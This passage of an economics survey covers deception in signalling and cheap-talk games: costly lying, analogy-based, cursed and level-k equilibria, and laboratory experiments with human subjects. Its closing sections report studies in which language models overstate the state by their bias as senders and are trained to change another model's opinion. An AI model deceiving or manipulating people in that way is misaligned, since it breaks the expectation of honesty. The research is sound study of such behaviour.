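In Kartik's model of costly lying, every claim overstates the state, yet the receiver works out the state exactly. Inflated letters of recommendation can work in the same way.

The seller who withholds proof says nothing false. If one seller in five has no proof, a receiver who hears nothing believes the product is bad with probability 5/6, whereas proof would have raised this to 1. The silence is harmless because the receiver rejects either way. A poker bet can't be a lie either, because it has no accepted meaning, but a large bet on a poor hand is a well-known kind of bluff. A true statement can also deceive if the listener draws the wrong conclusion from it, which some psychologists call paltering.

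The last row comes from the interval model with a bias of 0.04. A sender in state 0.19 truthfully reports the interval from 0.18 to 0.51, and the receiver chooses 0.345. If the sender had falsely reported the interval below, the receiver would have chosen 0.095, which is closer to 0.19.

No message deceives the receiver in a separating equilibrium, because each one leaves the receiver certain of the truth. The same is true in a babbling equilibrium where the receiver ignores every message, because its belief would have been the same whichever message the sender chose.

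In other pooling equilibria, the answer can depend on off-path beliefs, which are what the receiver would believe after a message that is never sent in equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the approval example, nobody makes a claim, and the receiver would treat an unexpected claim as proof that the state is bad. If the state is bad and the sender stays silent, the receiver assigns probability 1/2 to the bad state. If the sender had lied and said "good", the receiver would have been certain that the state was bad. The silence is therefore deceptive by Sobel's test, although the receiver would reject in both cases. It would not be deceptive if the receiver ignored unexpected claims.

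### Is anyone fooled if beliefs are right on average?

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, define deception more narrowly, as creating false beliefs and exploiting them, and conclude that it can't occur in a standard equilibrium. In the approval example, the receiver's belief after a claim is correct, so the sender has no mistake to exploit.

Sobel replies that a receiver whose beliefs are correct on average can still be worse informed in a particular case than it would have been after another message. The receiver knows that some claims will mislead it but not which ones, so it can avoid being misled only by ignoring every claim. In many equilibria, that would leave it worse off than being deceived sometimes. Poker players likewise know that opponents bluff, and still lose hands to bluffs.

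This reply justifies using the word, but it doesn't explain how anyone could profit from deception. The bad-state sender earns the same whether it makes the claim or stays silent. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, object to standard models partly because a manipulator that randomises must be indifferent between manipulating and not, and so gains nothing by manipulating.

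The problem is worse when the players are opponents. People do deceive their enemies, but Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, explains that free messages between players with opposed interests must be uninformative in equilibrium. If a message helped the receiver, it would hurt the sender, who would stop sending it.

To explain victims who would do better to ignore the deceiver, we need players whose beliefs are wrong on average. The three models below still assume that most players choose the best reply to their beliefs, but they relax belief consistency, the requirement that beliefs fit the strategies players use.

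### Players who know only averages

Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium describes players who learn from summary statistics. Each player sorts the situations in which others move into groups, called analogy classes. It knows how often the others take each action in a group as a whole, and assumes that they behave this way in every situation in the group. In equilibrium the averages must be correct, and each situation counts in proportion to how often play reaches it:

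expected behaviour in a group = Σ (probability of the situation × behaviour there) / Σ (probability of the situation)

If every situation has a group of its own, the players' expectations are correct everywhere and we are back to a standard equilibrium.

Ettinger and Jehiel introduce the idea with the popular belief that people who look you in the eye are honest. Honest people enjoy eye contact, while manipulative people slightly dislike it and make eye contact only when they have something to gain. Suppose that half of all people are honest, that something is at stake in a quarter of encounters, and that an observer trusts a person if it believes the probability that they are honest is at least 2/3. When something is at stake, everyone makes eye contact, so the correct belief is still 1/2. But the observer knows only how often each type makes eye contact overall, and honest people always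 do while manipulative people do a quarter of the time. It therefore concludes that the person is honest with probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5, and trusts everybody. With the payoffs of the approval example, it would lose 1/2 on average in each of these encounters, compared with 0 if it ignored eye contact.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain others' behaviour too much by character and too little by the situation.

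### Deception in a zero-sum game

Ettinger and Jehiel's main example is a zero-sum game played twice. Here is Sobel's simpler version, with the row player's winnings.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 3 |
| Bottom | 0 | 7 |

If both players are fully rational, the row player averages 35/9 per round, or about 7.8 in total. The column player can hold it to this amount by playing left with probability 4/9 in each round.

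Now suppose the row player is equally likely to be rational or coarse. A coarse row player puts both rounds into one group. The column player knows how often each type plays top, but it also groups the rounds together. The game then has the following equilibrium.

- The coarse row player plays top in both rounds.
- The rational row player plays top and then bottom.
- The column player starts with left. It then plays right if it saw top, and left if it saw bottom.

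The coarse row player knows that the column player plays left half the time, so it expects 4 from top and 3.5 from bottom, and always plays top.

The column player knows that the coarse type always plays top and the rational type does so half the time. In the first round it expects top with probability 3/4, so it goes left, where it expects to lose 3.75 rather than 4. After seeing top, it believes that the row player is coarse with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. It then expects top again with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, so it expects to lose about 4.2 by going left and 3.7 by going right. It goes right, and the rational row player wins 7 by playing bottom.

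The rational row player wins 12 in total and the coarse one wins 8, so the column player loses 10 on average instead of 7.8. Both types play top in the first round, so the column player should have learned nothing from it. With a belief of 1/2, it would have expected bottom half the time and played left, losing 2.5 instead of 5.

This differs from a reputation among rational players, such as the incumbent's in the chain-store game. The entrants' beliefs equal the prior on average, whereas the column player's belief that its opponent is coarse is certain to rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The incumbent's reputation also acts as a substitute for a commitment to fight, but commitment has no value in a zero-sum game, and the rational row player's whole gain comes from its opponent's mistake.

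In another of Ettinger and Jehiel's examples, an employer watches how an employee starts a job and then decides whether to supervise. Two thirds of employees are coarse. They shirk at the start and then work for two periods because the employer supervises them. The rest are rational. They work at the start, so the employer doesn't supervise them, and then they shirk twice. The employer knows only that coarse employees work two thirds of the time and rational ones a third of the time. When it sees an employee work at the start, it believes the employee is coarse with probability 4/5 and doesn't supervise. In fact only rational employees work at the start. Ettinger and Jehiel compare them to swindlers, who win trust by being more honest at first than an honest person would be.

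Analogy-based players can be wrong about how others behave in a particular situation, but their beliefs must match average behavior across each group of situations they treat as alike. Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, attributes these beliefs to learning from records of past play, which doesn't require players to know one another's payoffs. For groups that equilibrium play never reaches, he uses trembles to determine beliefs, as Kreps and Wilson do.

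The theory doesn't determine the groups. Jehiel suggests that they may reflect which statistics people receive, which features they notice, or how they simplify to learn faster, but nearly all applications take the groups as given. The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of unusual type in a reputation model. If the column player treated the two rounds separately, it could not be deceived in this way.

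### Players who underrate what a move reveals

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed cursed equilibrium in 2005 to explain the winner's curse. In an auction for an oil field, for example, the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the reserves, and bidders often fail to allow for this.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0 to a buyer, and the price is fixed at 1. The owner knows the quality and sells only if the car is bad. A fully cursed buyer knows that half of owners are willing to sell but doesn't connect this with quality. The buyer therefore thinks the car is worth 1.5 on average, buys it, and always loses 1.

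Most people are probably not so naive, so the model has a parameter χ between 0 and 1. A player with cursedness χ replies as if others behaved as follows:

perceived strategy = χ × (average over all types) + (1 − χ) × (true strategy of each type)

At χ = 0 this is standard equilibrium, and at χ = 1 the player is fully cursed. In the example, the buyer expects a car that is for sale to be worth 1.5χ, and so buys if χ is above 2/3.

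Eyster and Rabin's definition treats players as choosing complete plans at the start of the game, so players do not revise their beliefs as moves unfold. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, apply the idea to each stage of a game and add sequential rationality. They show that after each move

new belief = χ × (earlier belief) + (1 − χ) × (belief from Bayes' rule)

Players therefore update in the right direction but not far enough.

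In the approval example, suppose that a false claim costs 0.8 and the receiver has cursedness 1/3. The bad-state sender claims with probability *b*. The receiver will randomise only if its belief after a claim is 2/3:

1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/(1 + *b*) = 2/3

This gives 1/(1 + *b*) = 3/4, so *b* = 1/3. The bad-state sender now lies a third of the time instead of half. The receiver still approves 80 percent of claims, since the approval rate that makes the bad-state sender indifferent doesn't depend on what the receiver believes. In general, *b* = (2 − 3χ)/(4 − 3χ).

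| Receiver's cursedness | False claims in the bad state | Approval | Receiver, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 1/3 | 33% | 53% | 0.13 |
| 1/2 | 20% | 48% | 0.24 |
| Above 2/3 | no claims | 0% | 0 |

The receiver gains, up to a point, from giving the sender's favourable claims too little weight, because the sender then has to lie less often to be believed. Above 2/3 the receiver would reject even if no claim were false, so the sender stops making claims. The used-car buyer loses from the same mistake, because an owner's willingness to sell is bad news and the buyer underreacts to it.

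Cursed players also learn from repetition. *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2023), by Fong, Lin and Palfrey, gives an example in which a broadcaster always tells the truth about two equally likely states. A listener with cursedness χ believes the state is good with probability 1 − χ/2 after hearing "good" once and 1 − χ²/2 after hearing it twice, whereas a rational listener would learn nothing from the second announcement. With χ = 3/4 and the threshold of the approval example, the cursed listener would reject after one announcement, at a belief of 0.625, and approve after two, at 0.72.

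Cursedness also limits off-path beliefs, because a player never lowers the probability of a state below χ times its earlier value. Suppose that the prior on the good state is 4/5 and a false claim costs the sender 0.8. In one sequential equilibrium the sender claims "good" in both states, because the receiver would take silence as a sign that the state is bad. A cursed receiver's belief after silence is at least 0.8χ. If χ is above 5/6, this belief exceeds 2/3, so the receiver would approve even after silence and the equilibrium fails. Fong and colleagues prove that a pooling equilibrium that exists at one level of cursedness also exists at every lower level, but may disappear at higher ones.

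Cohen and Li offer a rival extension in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022). Their players infer correctly from moves they have seen, but underrate how much the moves they haven't seen depend on earlier events. In the approval example, this makes the sender cursed instead of the receiver, because the sender underrates how much the reply depends on its message. Suppose the sender puts a weight of 1/4 on the receiver replying the same way to a claim and to silence. If the receiver approves all claims and rejects after silence, the sender thinks a claim raises its chance of approval by only 0.75. A false claim lowers its payoff by 0.8, so the sender tells the truth, and the receiver is right to approve.

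The two extensions therefore relax different parts of belief consistency. Fong and colleagues' players misread the link between what others know and what others do, including for moves they have already observed, while Cohen and Li's players misread how others will respond. Both models measure the mistake with a single number and use a version of Kreps and Wilson's trembles to determine beliefs after unexpected moves. But in Fong and colleagues' model, a player works out others' average behaviour from its own distorted belief, so in later rounds even its averages can be wrong. Their equilibrium is therefore harder to defend as the result of long experience than one with analogy-based players, whose averages match actual play.

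### Players who think a fixed number of steps ahead

Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies put a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais, but they landed in Normandy. Crawford uses a simplified version of this story to ask why the Germans believed a message that was so easy to fake. He also asks why the Allies, if they expected the Germans to believe it, didn't pretend to be heading for Normandy and take Calais, the more valuable target.

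Crawford had proposed an answer in 2003. As Sobel describes the model, one player in a zero-sum game announces what it will do before both move. Some senders always tell the truth and others always lie. Some receivers believe the announcement and others expect the opposite. The remaining, sophisticated players know how common each type is and choose the best reply. Theorists now call models of this kind level-k. These models begin with a naive type, usually one that takes messages literally, and each further type plays the best reply to the one before.

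To see how this can solve the puzzles, suppose that an undefended Calais is worth 1.4 to the attacker, an undefended Normandy is worth 1, and a defended target is worth nothing. In the standard equilibrium, the defender ignores the message and the attacker has an expected payoff of 0.58. If we start from a receiver who believes the message, we get the following types.

| Player | Share | Message | Move |
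|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker that expects belief | 1/2 | "Normandy" | Attacks Calais |
| Attacker that expects disbelief | 1/4 | "Calais" | Attacks Calais |
| Sophisticated attacker | 1/4 | "Calais" | Attacks Normandy |
| Defender that believes | 1/2 | | Defends the place named |
| Defender that disbelieves | 1/4 | | Defends the other place |
| Sophisticated defender | 1/4 | | Always defends Calais |

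The sophisticated attacker earns 1 whenever it faces a believer or a sophisticated defender, so it averages 0.75. If it said "Normandy" and attacked Calais, only believers would leave Calais undefended, and it would average 1.4 × 1/2 = 0.7.

The sophisticated defender knows that an attacker who says "Calais" is equally likely to go to either place. Defending Calais loses 0.5 on average and defending Normandy loses 0.7, so it defends Calais. After "Normandy", it expects an attack on Calais and defends Calais again. A sophisticated attacker therefore beats it every time by attacking Normandy, but the defender would lose more by leaving Calais open to the cruder attackers. The sophisticated attacker settles for Normandy because so many others attack Calais that well-informed defenders guard it.

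A player can deceive an opponent with a true message if the opponent expects a lie. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, which Crawford also discusses, the general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and is caught.

Level-k models relax belief consistency more than the other models do. The beliefs of unsophisticated types don't have to match anyone's actual behaviour, even on average. The literal meaning of the message is the starting point, and each type's place in the chain of best replies determines what it expects. Sophisticated players must still have correct beliefs about everyone, including one another. If they are common enough, every type gets the same average payoff as in the standard equilibrium, and players no longer gain from deception.

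Ettinger and Jehiel point out that in Crawford's model only players who follow fixed rules lose more than the standard equilibrium payoff. In the example above, believers lose 0.95 on average, while sophisticated defenders lose only 0.25. In Ettinger and Jehiel's own example, the column player chooses the best reply to accurate statistics and still loses more than it should.

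## Do people and computer players behave as these equilibria predict?

Economists test these models by having people play the games for money, with earnings that depend on the payoffs in the game. A computer usually pairs each sender with a new receiver in every round so that nobody can build a reputation. The game often runs for 20 rounds or more to give people time to learn. Researchers usually observe only the subjects' choices and have to infer their beliefs from them.

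### Costly signals

Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the intuitive criterion in 1992, using signalling games with one equilibrium that satisfies the criterion and another that doesn't. Subjects often settled on the one that does, but earlier play could also lead them to the other. Under the criterion, a receiver who sees an unexpected move works out which type could gain from it. Real receivers also remember which types have made that move before, as they do in Clark and Fudenberg's learning model.

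Blume and colleagues describe an experiment by De Jaegher, Rosenkranz and Weitzel in which a fee for sending a message helped people choose between equilibria. One of two states was more likely, and both players earned money if the receiver guessed the state correctly. The sender could pay a small fee to send a single message with no agreed meaning, or could send nothing. In one separating equilibrium the message stands for the rare state, and in another it stands for the common one. The first is cheaper because the sender pays less often, and most play ended up there. Both moves occur in both equilibria, so restrictions on off-path beliefs cannot rule out either one. The same tendency appeared, more weakly, when the message was free. This pattern fits what linguists call Horn's rule, the use of unusual expressions for unusual events.

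### Can people give a message its meaning?

In a 1998 experiment, Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong and two co-authors tested whether people get stuck in a babbling equilibrium when they have no shared language. Six senders and six receivers played for 20 rounds with two equally likely states and two messages, A and B. Both players in a pair earned money only if the receiver's action fitted the state. The labels gave no clear hint about which message went with which state, but everyone could see the states and messages from earlier rounds.

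In the first round, the receiver's action matched the state 48 percent of the time, no better than chance. This rose to 74 percent by round 10 and 95 percent by round 20, and 11 of the 15 groups ended with perfect communication. Even when the researchers gave each participant a private set of labels, so that no message could stand out, three groups averaged 100 percent by the last round.

People learn more slowly when they see less of the past or have more to agree on. In a later experiment by Bruner and colleagues, subjects saw only their own pair's result in each round. With two equally likely states, they reached about 80 percent success after 60 rounds. With three states, only three of ten sessions ended with every state having its own message, and many of the others had partial success that didn't match any equilibrium. A population still learning a language can convey some information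 for a long time without everyone's beliefs fitting everyone's strategies.

### Senders who reveal too much

The interval model's broadest prediction is that more information passes between players whose interests are closer, and this holds up well when interests conflict. In 1995 Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji had senders and receivers play a version with four states and found this pattern. But when interests were further apart, no equilibrium could explain the choices.

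Cai and Wang (2006) studied what happens when the sender's bias is large. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a number from 1 to 9. The sender named a set of states, such as {5, 7, 9}, and the computer showed the receiver one number drawn at random from that set. With a large enough bias, every equilibrium is uninformative, so the receiver should ignore the number. In the experiment, however, the numbers carried information and receivers acted on them. Experimenters call this over-communication. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese subjects in games with three and five states.

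Receivers got more information from the messages than is possible in equilibrium. Extra information should help both sides, so senders and receivers would both have earned more than in equilibrium if receivers had interpreted the messages correctly. They earned about the same because receivers used the information poorly, partly by trusting the wrong messages.

In a 1999 experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, this trust cost buyers money. A seller knew whether an asset was of low, medium or high quality, and a buyer made an offer. Given the payoffs, no trade should occur, with or without talk. When sellers could make free claims about quality, more trades took place, mainly because buyers believed exaggerated claims and bid more than the asset was worth.

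### Thinking a few steps ahead

Cai and Wang explain their results with a level-k model in which the simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes the message. A related experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer is easier to work through. The state is a whole number from 1 to 5, the sender names a number, and the receiver then picks a number. Suppose the receiver wants to match the state, and the sender wants the receiver to pick a number 2 higher than the state.

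| State | Truthful sender | Sender that expects belief | Sender one step further on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The sender in the third column adds 2 to the state, up to a maximum of 5. A receiver who expects this picks 1 after hearing "3", 2 after "4", and 4 after "5", which could come from any of the top three states. The sender in the last column expects that receiver, so it almost always says "5". A receiver who expects this sender learns very little from "5" and picks 3, the best choice without any message. A few more steps of reasoning lead to babbling, which is the only equilibrium here. But in a population that contains all these types, a "1" or a "2" still reveals a low state.

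Cai and Wang assigned a subject to a type if more than 60 percent of the subject's choices fitted it, which classified 75 percent of their subjects. Few were simple truth-tellers or believers. Most of the classified senders were one or two steps of reasoning ahead of truth-tellers, while the most common types of receiver were two steps ahead of believers or gave the best reply to how people actually played. Over-communication didn't raise earnings because honest senders seldom met trusting receivers.

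The level-k model also predicts which messages people send, something equilibrium theory does not determine. It predicts that senders who reason two steps ahead always send the highest message, "9", which was by far the most frequent in Cai and Wang's data.

### Or do people dislike lying?

Senders who dislike lying would also reveal more than purely selfish senders. Wang and colleagues filmed senders' eyes and found that their pupils widened more when the lie was larger, which could reflect guilt or mental effort. Daniel Wood used data from a similar game to fit a model that combined limited reasoning with a preference for honesty. Both helped explain the choices, but limited reasoning mattered more.

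A dislike of lying also can't explain why receivers trust too much. If senders were honest because they disliked lying, and receivers knew it, receivers would be right to believe them and both would earn more. An explanation has to include receivers with mistaken beliefs, as the level-k model does.

Experience sometimes corrects those mistakes, but not always. In a 2001 experiment by Blume, DeJong and two co-authors, one type of sender wanted the receiver to recognise it, and a second type preferred being mistaken for the first to being recognised. After 40 rounds, the first type was still getting its favourite action every time, although no equilibrium of the game includes that action. The second type often copied the first, but it also often asked for the action it liked best, which revealed its type. It never copied the first type often enough to make receivers stop trusting senders who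 claimed to be that type.

Blume and colleagues conclude that experiments with one sender and one receiver have found over-communication since the earliest studies, meaning that senders convey more information than equilibrium predicts. They note one exception, an experiment in which people traded cheap-talk information in a market and conveyed less than predicted. They also conclude that learning and level-k reasoning explain some of the pattern, and that tests designed to choose among equilibria have had limited success.

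Farrell's neologism test can reject every equilibrium of a game, but it predicts behaviour better when treated as a matter of degree. De Groot Ruiz, Offerman and Onderstal measured how strongly senders are tempted by claims that receivers ought to believe, and found that people strayed further from an equilibrium when that temptation was stronger.

### Two senders and contradictory reports

In Battaglini's solution with two senders, the receiver asks each sender about the dimension on which it has no reason to mislead. In one experiment that Blume and colleagues review, the state had a horizontal and a vertical part, each with two possible values. Receivers identified the state more often with two senders than with one. The researchers then removed one of the four states, so that the two reports together could point to a state that didn't exist. Full revelation was still an equilibrium, but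 it now depended on what the receiver would believe after such a contradiction. Subjects followed this equilibrium less often, which suggests that players are less likely to reach an equilibrium that depends on arbitrary off-path beliefs.

Vespa and Wilson's subjects came close to full revelation when the dimensions without conflict were the ones shown on the screen. When subjects had to rotate the axes to find those dimensions, senders exaggerated in the direction they favoured and full revelation disappeared. The rotation doesn't change the theory's prediction, so the subjects' difficulty was in finding the equilibrium.

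### Silence

When senders may stay silent but may not lie, unravelling should reveal everything. Experiments usually find that senders disclose too little, the opposite of over-communication. According to *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021), Jin, Luca and Martin found that receivers weren't suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing, so senders could benefit from hiding bad news. Field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades also found incomplete unravelling.

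Receivers make a similar mistake with vague statements. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters ran a game in which a leader knew whether the return to a joint project was low, intermediate or high, and a follower decided whether to contribute. When leaders could make only precise statements, they often claimed an intermediate return was high. When they could also be vague, they used vague statements for the intermediate return. A careful follower could have worked out the return from this, but followers didn't, so leaders could keep being vague.

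Receivers therefore believe too many claims and infer too little from silence and vagueness. In both cases they pay too little attention to why the sender chose that message, as players do in cursed equilibrium.

### Varying commitment and verifiability together

Fréchette and colleagues study cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion in a single experiment. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. The receiver should therefore guess red only if the probability of red is at least 1/2. Before the sender's message, that probability is 1/3.

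Each round has three stages.

1. The sender publicly chooses a rule that gives the probability of each message for a red ball and for a blue ball. The messages are "red", "blue" and a blank.
2. The sender sees the ball and may privately change the message probabilities for that colour.
3. The receiver sees the public rule and a message, and guesses. The message comes from the public rule with a fixed probability, which both players know, and otherwise from the private revision.

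That probability, the sender's degree of commitment, was 20, 80 or 100 percent. In half of the treatments messages were unverifiable, so senders could say anything. In the other half they were verifiable, so senders could leave the message blank but couldn't name the wrong colour. The subjects were 384 New York University students, each in only one of the six treatments. They played 25 rounds, and the main analysis uses the last ten.

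When messages are unverifiable, the theory and the numbers are the same as for the weak institutions discussed earlier. A fully committed sender should report every red ball and half of the blue ones as "red", while at 20 percent commitment the sender's messages should have no effect. The sender should therefore convey more information as commitment increases.

With verifiable messages, the effect of commitment should be reversed. Without commitment, unravelling reveals the colour. A fully committed sender does better because it can promise to hide good news, leaving the message blank for every red ball as well as for half of the blue ones. A blank message then means the ball is red with probability 1/2, so the receiver guesses red.

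The table shows how much information senders conveyed, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses that a receiver using Bayes' rule would make. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal the colour every time.

| | Commitment 20% | Commitment 80% | Commitment 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
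| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As predicted, information rose with commitment when messages were unverifiable and fell when they were verifiable, although the drop from 0.90 to 0.85 was not statistically significant.

The same senders also behaved differently at the two stages. With 80 percent commitment and unverifiable messages, their public rules scored 0.43 but their private revisions scored only 0.02, because senders broke their promise to report blue balls. With verifiable messages, the public rules scored 0.83 and the revisions 0.99, because senders who had promised to hide red balls then showed them.

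Receivers understood that the public rule meant less when the sender could usually break it, so in this respect their beliefs depended on the sender's incentives, as equilibrium requires. At 100 percent commitment, they guessed red much more often when the rule made red more likely, but at 20 percent they almost ignored the rule.

### Senders who don't use their commitment

With full commitment, the score should be the same whether or not messages are verifiable, but it was 0.77 with verifiable messages and 0.34 with unverifiable ones. Fréchette and colleagues consider whether receivers could have caused the gap. Real receivers are less predictable than Bayesian ones and don't reliably guess red at a belief of exactly 1/2, so a sender does better by being more honest than the theory predicts. The best replies to the actual receivers would have scored 0.60 with unverifiable messages and 0.75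 with verifiable ones. The difference between these two scores is only about a third of the observed gap. For a sender who always reports red balls as "red", a score of 0.60 means truthfully reporting about 63 percent of blue balls instead of half. So with unverifiable messages, senders should have revealed more than predicted, but they revealed less.

Most of the gap came from senders who behaved as if they had no commitment, which the researchers call commitment blindness. At 80 percent commitment with unverifiable messages, about 30 percent of strategies were to send "red" whatever the ball's colour, in both the public rule and the revision. Receivers learn nothing from this and should guess blue. Another 46 percent of strategies were close to equilibrium. With verifiable messages, about a third of strategies revealed the colour at both stages, which is what a sender without commitment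 should do. Commitment blindness therefore reduces the information receivers get when messages are unverifiable and increases it when they are verifiable.

A dislike of lying would have led senders to convey more information when messages were unverifiable, but only about 9 percent of strategies fit that pattern. Fréchette and colleagues then fitted a model in which senders choose among the typical strategies in the data, and both players make mistakes less often when they would lose more from them. The model reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap. Their data can't show why some senders are blind to commitment. These senders may misunderstand what a binding rule does or expect receivers to ignore it.

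Other laboratory tests of Bayesian persuasion simplified the sender's task, and the results were closer to the theory. In a 2017 experiment by Quyen Nguyen, senders picked from a short list of ready-made rules, and a large share chose the best one given how receivers behaved. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov found that average strategies were close to equilibrium, and that senders got more out of receivers by designing information than by offering them money. Senders seem to have difficulty partly because they must find a good rule themselves.

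### Language models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the interval model to eight language models. In each prompt, they stated the rules, the payoffs, the bias and the exact state, and asked for a single message. They tested five levels of bias, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and wording, and collected 39,569 messages. A statistical procedure acted as the receiver, estimating the state from each message.

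The next table shows what share of the information about the state the messages conveyed, averaged over seven of the eight models. It leaves out Llama 3.3, which broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Like human senders, the models conveyed less information as interests moved apart, but still more than in equilibrium, here 1.8 to 4.5 times as much. They behaved more uniformly than people do, mostly stating the true value plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the numbers they sent were within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the wording stressed honesty or payoffs.

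Cai and Wang would classify a sender like this as one step beyond truth-telling, because adding the bias is the best reply to a receiver who believes every number. Human senders vary in how many steps they take, while nearly all the models took only one. Most of the numbers are false as statements about the state, so it would be wrong to call this honesty. But a bare "0.54" may also mean "choose 0.54", and in that case it accurately states what the sender wants.

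The models' strategy is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game described in the prompt, because a receiver who discounts the exaggeration gives the sender a reason to exaggerate more. In this study, however, the receiver was a procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it would have learned to undo any constant exaggeration. A sender whose receiver adjusts to whatever rule the sender follows is in the same position as one who can commit to a rule, and in the interval model a committed sender does best by revealing everything. The models therefore lost less payoff than they would have in equilibrium.

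### What the models can do when prompted

In a second test the researchers told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20 to 64 percent. These four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other four models almost never named a correct interval. Following the hint usually left the sender worse off, because the receiver then learned less.

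A model can answer correctly by working out the boundaries or by remembering a textbook formula. To separate the two, the researchers gave the models an interval count that no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the count and stated the true intervals in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, while the other models did so in 2 percent or fewer. GPT-5.5 often answered with labels such as "Interval 9" that matched the impossible count, so its earlier success may not have come from solving the game.

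The first analysis of these messages wrongly showed GPT-5.5 conveying very little, when the model was stating the equilibrium intervals to six decimal places. The program had treated "Interval 7" and "the state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as numbers on the same scale. The researchers found the error by reading the messages. Experiments with human subjects usually avoid this problem by giving people a fixed list of messages.

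A one-shot prompt can show what a model does by default and what it can do with a hint, but not how it would adapt to a receiver that learns, which most of the human experiments were designed to test. Each model answers in much the same way every time, so 39,569 messages from eight models are more like thousands of answers from each of eight people than data from thousands of human subjects. The study also doesn't show what the models would do when being vague would benefit them.

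Language models have played receivers too. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Without special instructions, large models roughly followed Bayes' rule, while smaller ones followed it less closely. People often depart from the rule, so a large model is a poor substitute for a human receiver unless researchers adjust it. One adjustment that worked was telling the model to average its prior with the Bayesian answer, as cursed players do.

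Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the Bayesian persuasion framework to train sender models to change another model's opinion. Even a small model became much more persuasive. But during training the sender saw the true state before writing its message, and no rule bound what it could say. This is closer to cheap talk than to persuasion with commitment, so the result doesn't show whether models avoid the commitment blindness found in people.
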